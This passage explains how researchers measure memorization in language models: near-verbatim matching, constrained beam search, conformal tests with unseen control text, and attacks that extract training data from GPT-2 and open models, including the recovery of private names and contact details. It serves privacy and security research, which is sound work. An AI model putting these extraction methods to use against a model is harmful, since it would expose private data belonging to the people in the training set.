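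Suppose the true suffix is "we met at noon on Friday", and treat each word as a token. The output "we met at noon on Monday" has a distance of 1 by both measures. The output "so we met at noon on" has a Hamming distance of 6, because the extra word at the start shifts the others so that no position matches. Its Levenshtein distance is 2, because deleting "so" and adding "Friday" restores the original.

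A program computes the Levenshtein distance by filling in a table. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i tokens of the output v and the first j tokens of the suffix s, with D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. Then

D(i, j) = min{ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c },

where c is 0 if vᵢ and sⱼ are the same token and 1 if they differ. The three options correspond to deleting a token, inserting one, and keeping or replacing one.

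For texts of equal length, the Levenshtein distance is never larger than the Hamming distance, because replacing every mismatched token is always one way to edit the text. Levenshtein distance suits this test better because an added comma shifts every token after it, and Hamming distance compares tokens by position. The comma still counts as two edits, because it also pushes the last token past the 50-token limit. In a passage from Virginia Woolf's *Orlando* that quotes *Gulliver's Travels*, Llama 2 70B added two commas and replaced a period with a semicolon. The output ended before the final word, "Fraud", for a total distance of 5.

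With greedy decoding, a tester can apply the new rule almost for free, because there is only one output per passage to compare.

### Matches elsewhere in the training data

The standard test also records a failure when the model copies a different training document that begins the same way. When Carlini and colleagues searched the whole training set, outputs for passages that occurred 100 times matched some document about twice as often as they matched the expected suffix. The gap between the two match rates grew with repetition and reached 28.4 percentage points for passages that occurred 2,200 times, probably because a prefix that occurs more often has more chances to continue in different ways.

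This search doesn't solve the problem of the missing comma, because it looks for exact copies. The suffix array that makes it practical can't quickly find slightly altered ones. A distance rule accepts small changes, but it compares the output with only one suffix.

### The probability of a near match

When the model samples its output, many different texts may be close enough to count. The near-verbatim extraction probability is the chance that one attempt produces any of them. For a prompt p, a true suffix s and a tolerance of ε edits,

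p_z,ε = Σ Pr(v | p), where the sum includes every output v with distance(v, s) ≤ ε.

With ε = 0, only the exact suffix counts and the formula gives the ordinary suffix probability.

In the "careless people" example, the exact suffix has a probability of 0.1431, the version with the ellipsis has 0.1477, and another variant, two edits away, has 0.0671. The model therefore produces one of these three texts in more than a third of attempts (0.3579). The total probability of a near match is at least that high, because there are other close variants.

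Adding up all the variants directly is impossible in practice. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has about 1.6 million versions with at most one replaced token, since there are 50 positions and 31,999 alternatives for each. Allowing two replacements gives

1 + 50 × 31,999 + 1,225 × 31,999² ≈ 1.25 × 10¹²

versions, where 1,225 is the number of ways to choose two positions out of 50. The model would have to process each version separately. Nearly all of this work would be wasted on texts with almost no probability, such as a sentence from the novel with "jazz" in place of "the".

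A tester could instead sample many outputs and count how many are close enough, but this is as slow as it is for exact suffixes. For a true probability q, keeping the standard error below a fraction η of q takes a number of samples M of at least

(1 − q) / (η²q).

For q = 0.1% and η = 10%, this is about 100,000 samples per passage. Cooper and colleagues tried sampling on a *Gatsby* passage whose near-verbatim probability under Llama 2 7B is about 1%. After 30 samples, the 95% confidence interval still ran from zero to more than 10%.

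### Searching for the likely variants

Cooper and colleagues avoid most of this work with constrained beam search. If a model has memorized a passage, the exact suffix and its close variants should be among its most probable outputs, and beam search is designed to find probable outputs. Their version ranks texts by their probability under the chosen sampling method instead of the model's unmodified probabilities. With 20 beams and top-k sampling (k = 40), it works as follows:

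1. Run the model on the prefix and keep the 20 most probable first tokens. Each one starts a beam.
2. For each beam, compute the probabilities of the next token, keep the top 40 and rescale them to sum to one.
3. Extend each beam with each of its 40 tokens. This gives 800 texts, and the probability of each is the beam's probability times that of the new token.
4. Keep the 20 most probable texts as the new beams.
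5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the texts are 50 tokens long, but keep all 800 texts at the last step.
6. Measure the distance from each text to the true suffix, and add up the probabilities of those within the tolerance.

The total is a lower bound on the true near-verbatim probability, apart from tiny rounding errors. The 800 texts are all different, the search computes the exact probability of each, and adding the texts left out could not lower the total. The total is also the same on every run, unlike an estimate from random samples.

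A lower bound of zero would be valid but useless, so it matters which texts the search can miss. With 20 beams, it always finds any output with a probability above 1/21, or about 4.8%. It would drop such a text only if 20 others at the same step were at least as probable, which is impossible because the 21 probabilities would add up to more than one. All three versions of the "careless people" passage are above this limit. The search also found less probable variants, which raised the lower bound for outputs within five edits to 0.716, about five times the probability of an exact match.

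The search is not guaranteed to find less probable outputs, but it often does. For the Llama 2 7B passage, the bound from the search was 89% of the estimate from three runs of 10,000 samples each.

The table compares the cost of each method by the number of tokens the model has to process for one passage.

| Method | Tokens processed |
|---|---|
| One pass, exact suffix only | 100 |
| Constrained beam search with 20 beams | 1,030 |
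| 20 samples | 1,030 |
| 3,000 samples, enough to detect a probability of 0.1% | 147,050 |
| 100,000 samples, enough to estimate it with a 10% standard error | 4,900,050 |

The search takes the same amount of compute as drawing 20 samples because both process 20 tokens at each step after the prefix. If the near-verbatim probability is 1%, 20 random samples have an 18% chance of including at least one near match.

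Cooper and colleagues also developed a version that drops a text as soon as it can no longer end up within the tolerance. For the Hamming distance, this happens when the number of mismatches exceeds ε. For the Levenshtein distance, the program keeps the latest row of the table D and drops the text when every entry in that row exceeds ε. This frees beams for texts that could still qualify and lets the search stop early when none remain.

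Dropping texts this way can occasionally lower the bound, because a newly admitted text may displace a better one. In tests on *Winnie the Pooh* with three Llama 2 models, however, the version that drops texts always found at least as many extractable passages as the basic version. Doubling the number of beams to 40 added few passages. For the 70B model, the count rose from 962 to 988, while the running time nearly doubled.

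### How much exact matching misses

The table shows the share of passages that Cooper and colleagues counted as extractable with constrained beam search, using a probability threshold of 0.1%. The results for the two books come from the version that drops texts early.

| Model and text | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B, Wikipedia | 1.42% | 2.57% |
| Pythia 12B, Enron e-mails | 6.10% | 7.80% |
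| Llama 2 70B, *Winnie the Pooh* | 10.70% | 15.64% |
| Llama 2 70B, *The Great Gatsby* | 20.30% | 32.29% |

The search also misses some exact matches. For OLMo 2 32B, it finds that 1.42% of suffixes meet the threshold, while the one-pass calculation gives 1.61%. Allowing five edits raises the rate to about 60% above even this higher figure. The rate for greedy decoding rises proportionally more, from 0.61% to 1.62%, but greedy decoding still finds fewer passages than the search.

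Many of the additional passages have near-verbatim probabilities far above the threshold. In *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages were extractable from Llama 2 70B only when near matches counted, and their average near-verbatim probability was 8.6%. For about 80% of them, the exact suffix had a probability of zero, so a tester could not have found them by lowering the threshold for exact matches.

Larger models have more of these passages. For *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 2 7B had 76 and the 13B model had 208. Near matches in a small model can be an early sign of exact memorization in a larger one. Of the 7B model's 76 passages, 31 were exactly extractable from the 13B model, and of the 13B model's 208, 106 were exactly extractable from the 70B model.

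The type of text also affects how much of the near-verbatim probability belongs to the exact suffix. The researchers calculated this share for each extractable passage. For the Enron e-mails, the median share rose from 4.7% with Pythia 1B to 61.9% with Pythia 12B. For *The Great Gatsby*, it was 27.5% with Llama 2 7B and fell with larger models. For Wikipedia, it rose slightly with model size but stayed very low, starting at 0.03% with OLMo 2 7B.

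Among passages of *The Great Gatsby* extractable from all three Llama 2 models, the median near-verbatim probability rose from 3.7% for the smallest model to 69.3% for the largest, so the falling share does not mean that larger models memorized the book less well. The median share fell mainly because thousands more passages became extractable from the 70B model, which reproduced many of them in slightly different wording.

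Cooper and colleagues suggest that some of this variation comes from training on several editions of a book that differ in spelling and punctuation. If so, an output that nearly matches the tester's file may be an exact copy of another edition. They left the causes of the different patterns to future work.

### Choosing a tolerance

The tester chooses the tolerance, and no single value is right for every purpose. For a 50-token suffix, a tolerance of five edits lets up to one token in ten differ. At 50 edits, every 50-token output would match every such suffix.

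An edit count also treats all changes alike. A missing comma rarely matters, but one wrong digit makes a phone number unusable. For the Wikipedia entry on Yoshihiro Nikawadori, greedy decoding gave the wrong Olympic year, but a near-verbatim rule could still count that output as a success. That may be reasonable when testing for copied wording, but not when testing whether the model reveals a particular fact.

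Text that follows a template is a greater problem. A model that reproduces only the template of the Wikipedia entries on Polish villages can sometimes match a suffix exactly by guessing the compass direction. If the tolerance allows a wrong direction, every guess counts as a match, and the near-verbatim probability may be close to 100%.

A near match supports a weaker conclusion than an exact match. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues explain that a near match with a high enough probability is evidence that the training data contained the passage or a text within the tolerance, not that the model memorized that exact wording. The probability threshold also depends on the tolerance, because a wider tolerance includes more texts, whose probabilities are added together. A tester who changes the tolerance has to set the threshold again, using comparable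 text from outside the training data.

A five-edit limit still misses some obvious copies. Cooper and colleagues also scored the *Winnie the Pooh* outputs with BLEU, which measures, from 0 to 1, how many short runs of words two texts share. With a BLEU threshold of 0.75 for Llama 2 70B, 889 passages were extractable under both rules, 123 only under the BLEU threshold, and 6 only under the five-edit limit. Most of the 123 differed from the book in line breaks or punctuation style, which can change many tokens without changing the words. The 6 had small changes in unusual text such as invented words, which broke up the runs that BLEU counts.

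Testers can avoid relying on one tolerance by reporting the rate at every edit distance from zero to five. One search with a limit of five edits is enough, because the program can sort the outputs by distance afterward. In the *Winnie the Pooh* tests, separate searches for the smaller distances found only about 1% to 2% more passages.

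## Checking that a match reflects memorization

A language model can complete some passages that were not in its training data. Almost any model continues "1, 2, 3, 4" with "5, 6, 7, 8", and a model trained on thousands of software licenses can often complete a license that was not among them. When a tester draws a similarly predictable passage from the training data, a correct completion looks the same as memorization. The tester therefore needs a control that measures how often matches occur on text the model cannot have memorized.

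In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used GPT-2 as their control. It completed about 6% of the passages in the balanced sample from the Pile, while GPT-Neo 1.3B, which is similar in size, completed 40%. Most of the passages that GPT-2 completed were number sequences, repetitions of the same few tokens, or common phrases.

The control also suggests that larger GPT-Neo models complete more passages because they memorize more, not just because they predict all text better. If better general prediction explained the increase, the GPT-2 models should have shown a similar one, but their completion rate barely grew with size.

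The 6% could be too high or too low as an estimate of how predictable the passages are. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo both trained on web text, so GPT-2 may have memorized some of the same passages, which would make the estimate too high. But GPT-Neo had learned the general style of the Pile's code and technical documents, so it might complete more unseen passages of that kind than GPT-2 can, which would make the estimate too low. A tester can avoid both problems by using the same model and changing the text.

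### Why suffixes are usually 50 tokens long

A longer suffix makes a chance match less likely because the model has to get every token right. Suppose a model predicts an unfamiliar text so well that it gives each correct token a probability of 70%. It will produce the next 10 tokens exactly in about 3% of attempts, but the next 50 only about once in 56 million attempts.

To check their minimum match length, Nasr and colleagues looked for overlaps between RedPajama, a large public training dataset, and news articles written after it was created. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled this figure to 50 to be cautious. They also excluded outputs with little variety, such as repeated blank space or lists of numbers, which can match at any length.

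This check shows that writers rarely produce the same 25 tokens independently. That makes a match good evidence of memorization when the prompt is unrelated to the matched text, as in the attacks for which Nasr and colleagues used the check. A match is weaker evidence in discoverable extraction, because the model sees the first half of a passage and can use it to predict the rest.

In 2026, Cooper and colleagues measured how suffix length affects the prefix test. They drew 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, all in the training data of OLMo 2 32B. They drew another 5,000 passages as controls from entries dated 2024, after the training data ended. Every prefix had 50 tokens, and they tried every suffix length from 1 to 50 tokens.

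With a suffix of one token, greedy decoding was right for 65% of the training passages and 58% of the controls. With 50 tokens, it was right for 0.74% and 0.02%. The gap was widest at about three tokens, where it reached roughly 10 percentage points, but the model also completed about 22% of the controls at that length. Choosing the suffix length with the widest gap would therefore make individual matches weak evidence of memorization.

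Fifty tokens is a rule of thumb. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* equates it to roughly 37 words, compared with an average of 25 in the Pile, which contains a lot of code. How hard the text is to guess matters more than its length. A random seven-digit number is much shorter than 50 tokens, but a model that was not trained on it has a one in ten million chance of producing it. A long row of dashes may exceed 50 tokens and still be easy to complete.

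### Testing text the model has not seen

Hayes and colleagues needed a control because they allowed very large numbers of attempts, which might let a model produce a passage by luck. They compared 10,000 Enron e-mails from the training data of Pythia 2.8B with 10,000 unseen messages from a 2007 collection of spam. The model had at least a 90% chance of producing the suffix within 500,000 attempts for 4.4% of the Enron e-mails and 0.3% of the spam messages.

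By the formula for repeated attempts, a suffix meets this requirement if its probability is at least about one in 217,000, so the result suggests that even quite improbable suffixes can be evidence of memorization. But spam and office e-mail are different kinds of text. If Enron messages contain more standard replies and legal notices, a model could complete more of them without having seen them, and the 0.3% would underestimate chance matches. The difference between the two rates is probably too large for this to explain fully.

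In their 2025 study of books, Cooper and colleagues tested a different model, Phi 4, which completed only widely copied quotations from *We Were Eight Years in Power*. They also tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models' training.

One of these was the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, which they divided into about 62,000 overlapping passages. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no suffix had a probability as high as 10⁻¹⁵, even with 800-token prefixes. Their threshold for counting a suffix as extracted was 10⁻³, a trillion times higher.

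The two controls have different weaknesses, so their agreement is more convincing than either result alone. Phi 4 is a much smaller model than Llama 3.1 70B and may be worse at predicting prose. The new books could differ in style from those in Books3, but they were tested on the same Llama models as the training books. Both controls support the 0.1% threshold as a safe choice, though neither shows how far the threshold could be lowered before false positives appear.

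### The conformal test

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues use the controls to set the threshold with a conformal test, a statistical method that depends only on how scores rank. The tester first chooses a false-positive rate α, the highest acceptable probability of claiming memorization for a passage the model did not train on. The procedure has five steps.

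1. Choose the passages to test, and collect N controls of the same kind that the model has not trained on.
2. Fix the model, prompts, decoding method, scoring rule and α before looking at any scores.
3. Score every control, for example by its suffix probability, and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
4. Calculate K = ⌊α(N + 1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. The K-th highest control score is the threshold.
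5. Score each passage in the same way, and claim memorization only if its score is strictly above the threshold.

Suppose a tester has 999 controls and chooses a false-positive rate of 1%. Then K = 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so a passage must score higher than the tenth-highest control.

This works because a passage that the model has never seen, and that comes from the same source as the 999 controls, is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. Its chance of landing in the top ten is therefore 10/1,000, or 1%, whatever the distribution of scores. Ties count against the passage, so they can only lower the false-positive rate.

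The tester can also calculate a p-value for each passage s:

p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1).

If four of the 999 controls score at least as high as the passage, its p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%, and it passes at the 1% level. If ten do, the p-value is 1.1% and it fails. With N controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1), so a false-positive rate below 0.1% requires more than 999 controls.

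The guarantee holds only on average over the control samples the tester might have drawn. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the true false-positive rate exceeds the target for about 44% of possible samples, though it is at most 0.18% for 95% of all possible samples.

The false-positive rate also applies to each passage separately, so someone who tests 5,000 unseen passages at the 1% level should expect about 50 false claims. The simplest correction would divide the permitted error among the passages. Keeping the chance of any false claim below 0.1% would then require about five million controls.

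The test limits false claims of memorization, but it may miss some memorized passages, and it doesn't estimate how many.

### Choosing and cleaning the controls

The guarantee requires controls that the model has not seen and that resemble the passages under test. If some controls were in the training data, they may score very high and raise the threshold, so the test finds less memorization. If the controls are harder to predict than the passages under test, the threshold will be too low, and the false positive rate will be higher than the chosen rate.

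A text dated after the end of training may still contain passages the model has seen. Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of their 5,000 controls from 2024 contained older text that the model could have trained on, and ten of these had some of the highest scores. Removing the 12 raised the measured memorization rate from 0.44% to 3.06% at a false-positive rate of about 0.02%, the strictest that 5,000 controls allow.

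They also give an example of controls that don't match the main experiment. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization Through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, count a passage as memorized if a search finds a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. Their search never succeeded on random token strings or on sentences from recent news articles. But they ran these controls only on Pythia models, while their main results came from Llama 2 and Phi 1.5 and included famous quotations. When Cooper and colleagues tried a similar search on Llama 2 13B, with a looser definition of success, they found such a prompt for the 2026 Jalen Brunson quotation.

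Sometimes no closely matched control text exists. For example, there will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so a tester would have to use other mysteries or general English prose as controls. This weakens the conclusion, because Doyle's style might be more predictable to a model than the style of the controls.

### Results for Wikipedia

With greedy decoding, every passage scores either 0 or 1, so there is no range of thresholds to choose from. If the model completes m of the controls, the test can guarantee a false-positive rate of (m + 1)/(N + 1), which Cooper and colleagues call the false-positive floor. The table gives their results for OLMo 2 32B.

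| Suffix length | Training passages completed | False-positive floor | Floor divided by completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | about 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | about 5% |

A tester who used 10-token suffixes and no controls would have attributed the whole 7.54% to memorization, although the model completed unseen passages about a quarter as often. The comparison doesn't show which of the completed training passages the model had memorized. At 50 tokens, the floor comes from a single completed control, which was one of the 12 with older text, so the true share of chance matches at that length is probably below 5%.

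Cooper and colleagues subtract the floor from the completion rate and call the result the calibrated memorization rate. To see what this estimates, let g be the completion rate for training passages and f the rate for unseen ones. If the model completes a share m of training passages because it memorized them, and completes the others as often as it completes unseen passages, then

g = m + (1 − m)f, so m = (g − f)/(1 − f).

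For 10-token suffixes, this method gives 5.81%, while simple subtraction gives 5.70%. Subtraction is slightly lower because it also removes memorized passages that the model could have completed without memorizing them. For 50-token suffixes, both methods give about 0.70%.

These figures come with very different false-positive rates, so the apparent advantage of short suffixes may be misleading. Suffix probabilities allow a fairer comparison because the tester can set a separate threshold for each length to give the same false-positive rate. At a rate of 0.1%, the threshold was the fifth-highest control score. For 10-token suffixes, this was a probability of 95%, because the model gave very high probabilities to several continuations it had never been trained on. For 50-token suffixes, it was about one in 112,000.

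After subtraction, the calibrated rate was 1.06% for 10-token suffixes and 2.64% for 50-token suffixes. The model completed fewer of the 50-token suffixes with greedy decoding, but the longer suffixes provided evidence of memorization for more passages.

The researchers also tested whether larger models memorize more or only predict better, the question that the GPT-2 baseline had been used to address. They compared three sizes of OLMo 2, each with its own threshold, using 50-token suffixes and sampling from the whole vocabulary. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, the calibrated rate was 7.62% for the model with 7 billion weights, 9.08% for 13 billion and 11.38% for 32 billion. At 0.1%, it was 2.74% for the smallest model and almost equal for the two larger ones, at 3.68% and 3.70%. These results support the 2022 conclusion that larger models memorize more, though the stricter test could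 not separate the two larger models.

### Thresholds for individual books

A single book requires a different approach because its overlapping passages are not independent draws from a larger population. Cooper and colleagues paired each of four books from Books3 with a later book by the same author. They removed the later book's quotations from older sources. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", for instance. They then set the threshold by taking the highest remaining suffix probability in the later book and rounding it up to the next power of ten.

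The table shows each book's coverage with Llama 3.1 70B, both at its own threshold and at one 100,000 times higher.

| Training book | Control book | Threshold | Coverage | Coverage at the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |

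The fourth book was *Killer Instinct*, a thriller by Joseph Finder. Only one of its passages scored above 10⁻²⁴, the threshold taken from his later thriller *The Oligarch's Daughter*. The model had trained on *Killer Instinct* but not on the later book, yet the two books' scores were nearly indistinguishable. The method therefore doesn't treat every book in the training data as memorized.

These thresholds have no guaranteed false-positive rate, because each is the highest score in one control book. Another book by the same author might contain a more predictable sentence and give a higher threshold. The conclusions would probably hold even if the thresholds were moderately too low, since most of the coverage remains in the last column, where the threshold is 100,000 times higher.

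A threshold for one kind of text may be too low for another. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the Wikipedia threshold was more than a trillion times higher than any of the book thresholds, so applying a novel's threshold to an encyclopedia could produce many false claims of memorization. Controls with older text account for some of that difference, but many Wikipedia entries also follow templates, and a model can complete such an entry without having seen it.

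### Prompts that supply the answer

Controls also show when a prompt gives away the text it is supposed to extract. When Cooper and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat Wikipedia passages, it exactly copied 70.1% of those from its training data and 70.6% of the later ones, which served as controls. Because so many controls score perfectly, the conformal test's threshold is also a perfect score, which no training passage can exceed. The test therefore supports no claim of memorization, and the tester doesn't need a special rule against such prompts.

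A model can also continue repetitive text without having memorized it. The 2020 attack on GPT-2 produced many false positives such as "I love you. I love you". The researchers filtered them out by comparing the model's probabilities with those of a smaller model or with how well a compression program shortened the text. In an informal check, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B also continues "green pizza telescope green pizza telescope" with high probability. Including similar repetitions in the controls raises the threshold without a separate filter.

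A summary in the prompt can leak an answer less obviously. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the coverage measure bmc@k, prompts fine-tuned models with detailed plot summaries of the passages they should produce. It counts any run of five or more words that matches the book. It removes five-word runs that also occur in the prompt, but a model can still assemble a match from names and phrases scattered through the summary.

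*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* argues that the paper it criticizes lacks the control needed to measure this effect, because it did not apply the same procedure to books published after the models were trained. The criticized paper does include a control with different fine-tuning data. GPT-4o scored 6.3% on *The Handmaid's Tale* before fine-tuning and 19.4% after fine-tuning on synthetic stories, but its longest exact match in a single output was 18 words in both cases. The score tripled while the longest match stayed the same length, which suggests that much of the increase could come from short matches.

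The criticism mainly affects the coverage percentages. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the reported coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no single output reproduced more than 20 consecutive words of its passage. But the longest exact match in the study was about 460 words, which neither chance nor a summary can plausibly explain.

### Whether extraction proves memorization

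Two papers from 2025 raise a more basic objection, that a model can complete a passage word for word even if the passage was not in its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues removed the sequences that a model had completed from its training data and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. The new model still completed some of the removed sequences. They conclude that long runs of identical tokens are not enough to define training membership, because a model can learn a passage from text that shares no such run with it.

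In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on increasing amounts of deduplicated text. When the training set was large enough, the models completed training passages about as often as unseen ones. The researchers therefore attributed the successful completions to generalization, the ability to apply learned patterns to new text.

Cooper and colleagues reply that neither paper removed near-copies of the training data from the text it treated as unseen. A model trained on the US Constitution with slightly different punctuation has, in practice, seen the Constitution. Under their definition, a passage counts as part of the training data if the data contains any text within a stated number of edits of it. They also argue that extracting a passage can still be good evidence of memorization when the probability of extracting it is well above that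 for comparable unseen text, even if some other procedure fails to distinguish the passage from such text.

The reply about near-copies is strongest against the retraining experiment, where some completed sequences still had near-duplicates in the training data. It doesn't cover every case, because Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues also trained a model to complete a chosen text using data designed for that purpose that didn't contain the text. An edit-distance rule could classify that text as unseen, although the model had learned it from the designed data.

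The result of Morris and colleagues is more consistent with the conformal test than the dispute suggests. If a model completes training passages and unseen passages equally often, the conformal test also gives no evidence of memorization. But the result for their models does not extend to OLMo 2 on Wikipedia or Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, where the training text scored far above the controls. The two sides also share an author, Percy Liang, who worked on both the retraining paper and the conformal-test paper.

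In *Guess or Recall?* (2025), Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier tried to separate memorization from prediction by training classifiers on a model's attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token. The categories that best fit these weights distinguished passages the model recalls because they occur many times in the training data from passages it guesses using its general knowledge of language. The researchers classed a significant proportion of extractable samples as guesses and argued for studying these separately.

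This approach labels individual passages, whereas subtracting a control rate only estimates how many matches in a sample are due to chance. But the labels are hard to check, because there is no independent record of which passages a model produced without having memorized them. A rare passage can also be both predictable and memorized, if training on it raised its already high probability.

Researchers still disagree about how similar a training text must be to a passage before the model counts as having seen it, and about how closely controls must match the text under test. Both choices can change the measured rate. For example, a stricter similarity requirement makes more completions look like generalization rather than memorization.

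## How much an attacker without the training data recovers

An attacker who doesn't have the training data needs prompts that make the model produce memorized passages, enough attempts, and a way to tell training text from everything else the model writes.

Suppose a company trains a model on its support e-mails, and one of them contains a customer's home address. An outsider doesn't know the e-mail exists, so they have to guess prompts and may need many. If the model prints the address, it will look just like the plausible addresses the model makes up.

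### The attack on GPT-2

Carlini and colleagues faced all three problems when they attacked GPT-2 in 2020, because OpenAI had not released its training data. They generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each, using each of these methods for a third of them:

- They gave the model only the special token that starts a new text, then used top-k sampling with k = 40.
- They started at a temperature of 10 and lowered it to 1 over the first 20 tokens. The samples therefore began in many different ways before settling into more probable text.
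- They prompted the model with 5 to 10 tokens from web pages that they had collected separately from OpenAI.

Reading all 600,000 samples would have taken too long, so the researchers ranked them with six scores. The simplest was the probability GPT-2 gave to the text. The better scores filtered out repetitive samples by comparing GPT-2's result with that of a smaller model or a compression program. A sample was more likely to be memorized if GPT-2 gave it a high probability but the compression program could barely shorten it.

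The three methods and six scores produced 18 rankings. The researchers picked 100 samples from the top 1,000 in each ranking, favoring those near the top, and searched the web for each one by hand. OpenAI then checked the candidates against the training data. In total, 604 of the 1,800 samples, about a third, were distinct memorized examples. Web prompts with the compression score yielded 67 memorized samples out of 100, while the empty prompt with GPT-2's probability alone yielded only 9.

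The 604 examples included 46 with the names of people who were not in the news and 32 with contact details, half of which belonged to private individuals.

Finding 604 memorized samples shows that the attack worked, but it is weak evidence of how much GPT-2 had memorized. The researchers checked only 1,800 samples, so they could not have found more than that. Their success rate of one third can't be applied to the 598,200 samples they didn't check, because they picked the samples most likely to be memorized. Even if GPT-2 had copied all 256 tokens of all 604 samples, the copied text would be less than 0.002% of its 40-gigabyte training set, at about four characters per token.

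The choice of prompts also limited how much the attack recovered. With greedy decoding, GPT-2 correctly gave the first 25 digits of pi when prompted with "3.14159" and the first 799 when prompted with "pi is 3.14159".

The web prompts had led to 273 memorized samples, but sending the same prompt again did not reliably reproduce any of them. Nearly all of them reappeared with high probability when the researchers gave the model all the text leading up to the memorized part. The attack had therefore relied on the model generating a suitable opening by chance before it could continue with the memorized passage.

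### Searching the training data automatically

Later tests with true prefixes found that many models had memorized roughly 1% of their training data, far more than the attack on GPT-2 had recovered. Nasr and colleagues considered two explanations for the gap. True prefixes might make models copy much more text than an attacker's prompts do, or attacks might already produce a lot of training text that researchers had no practical way to check.

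To find out which was right, they ran a similar attack on nine open models with public training data. They downloaded 100 megabytes of Wikipedia text, used random five-token pieces of it as prompts, and generated one output per prompt until they had a billion tokens from each model. A program then used a suffix array to search the model's training data for every stretch of at least 50 tokens in the output.

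| Model | Share of generated tokens inside a copied stretch | Different 50-token strings copied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.160% | 365,479 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.236% | 444,948 |
| GPT-Neo 6B | 0.220% | 591,475 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.453% | 811,384 |
| Pythia 1.4B, deduplicated data | 0.578% | 837,582 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.548% | 1,281,172 |
| Pythia 6.9B, deduplicated data | 0.596% | 1,313,758 |
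| RedPajama 3B | 0.772% | 1,596,928 |
| RedPajama 7B | 1.438% | 2,899,995 |

The table gives two measures because the share of copied tokens can mislead on its own. A model that printed the same software license thousands of times would have a high share but reveal very little of its training data.

The numbers in the last column are not directly comparable with the 604 examples from GPT-2, because a single copied passage contains many overlapping strings. A copied stretch of 100 tokens contains 51 strings of 50 tokens. If GPT-2 had copied all 256 tokens of each of the 604 samples, the samples would contain about 125,000 such strings. Nasr and colleagues also generated more than six times as much text from each model as the 2020 attack did from GPT-2.

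They concluded that the second explanation was mostly correct, and that the earlier attack had seemed weak because researchers could check so little of its output. Generating more text accounts for some of the increase, but it would not have helped without an automatic search, since nobody could check a billion tokens by hand.

### What a longer attack finds

An attacker who generates more text will recover more training data. When Nasr and colleagues generated 500 times as much text from GPT-Neo 6B, the number of different copied strings rose about 50-fold, to over 30 million. The count was still growing almost steadily after several hundred billion tokens.

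A short attack can also rank models incorrectly. In the first billion tokens, Pythia 1.4B produced more copied strings than GPT-Neo 6B. Over a much longer run, Pythia increasingly repeated strings it had already produced, and GPT-Neo overtook it.

The researchers wanted to estimate how much an unlimited attack would find. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch and mark N fish, release them, later catch K fish, and count how many of these, L, have a mark. The estimated total is

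N × K / L.

If biologists mark 100 fish and 10 of the next 50 they catch have a mark, they estimate the population at 500. But this assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch, and memorized strings are not equally likely to appear. A common license will probably turn up in both samples, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of memorized strings too low.

Nasr and colleagues therefore used the Good–Turing method, which estimates how likely the next copied string is to be new. In its basic form, if an attacker has seen n copied strings, counting repeats, and n₁ of them have appeared exactly once, then

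Pr(next copied string is new) ≈ n₁ / n.

If the attacker has seen 1,000 strings and 300 of them have appeared only once, the next copied string has about a 30% chance of being new. A program can simulate a much longer attack by updating the counts and repeating the calculation.

This method gave higher lower bounds than the alternatives tested, but it still underestimated the total when it had too little data. From the first billion tokens of GPT-Neo 6B output, it predicted about 3.6 million different strings, while the longer run found over 30 million. A short attack can therefore greatly underestimate what a more persistent attacker could recover.

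### Testing and attacking the same sequences

Nasr and colleagues also used the long run on GPT-Neo 6B to compare the attack directly with discoverable extraction. They took 16,647 sequences from the Pile that earlier researchers had tested with true prefixes and checked which ones the attack had also recovered.

| | Test succeeded | Test failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack recovered the sequence | 1,799 | 618 | 2,417 |
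| Attack did not recover it | 3,211 | 11,019 | 14,230 |
| Total | 5,010 | 11,637 | 16,647 |

The attack recovered 1,799 of the 5,010 sequences that the test found, or 36%. The test missed 618 of the 2,417 sequences that the attack recovered, or 26%. Nasr and colleagues suspect that the test missed them because it used greedy decoding.

The test still helps predict which sequences an attacker will recover. The attack recovered 36% of the sequences that passed the test but only 5% of those that failed.

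Nasr and colleagues call the test a "reasonably tight" description of what an adversary can extract. This is fair for the totals, since the test found about twice as many sequences as the attack. It is less accurate for individual sequences, because the attack missed most of those the test found.

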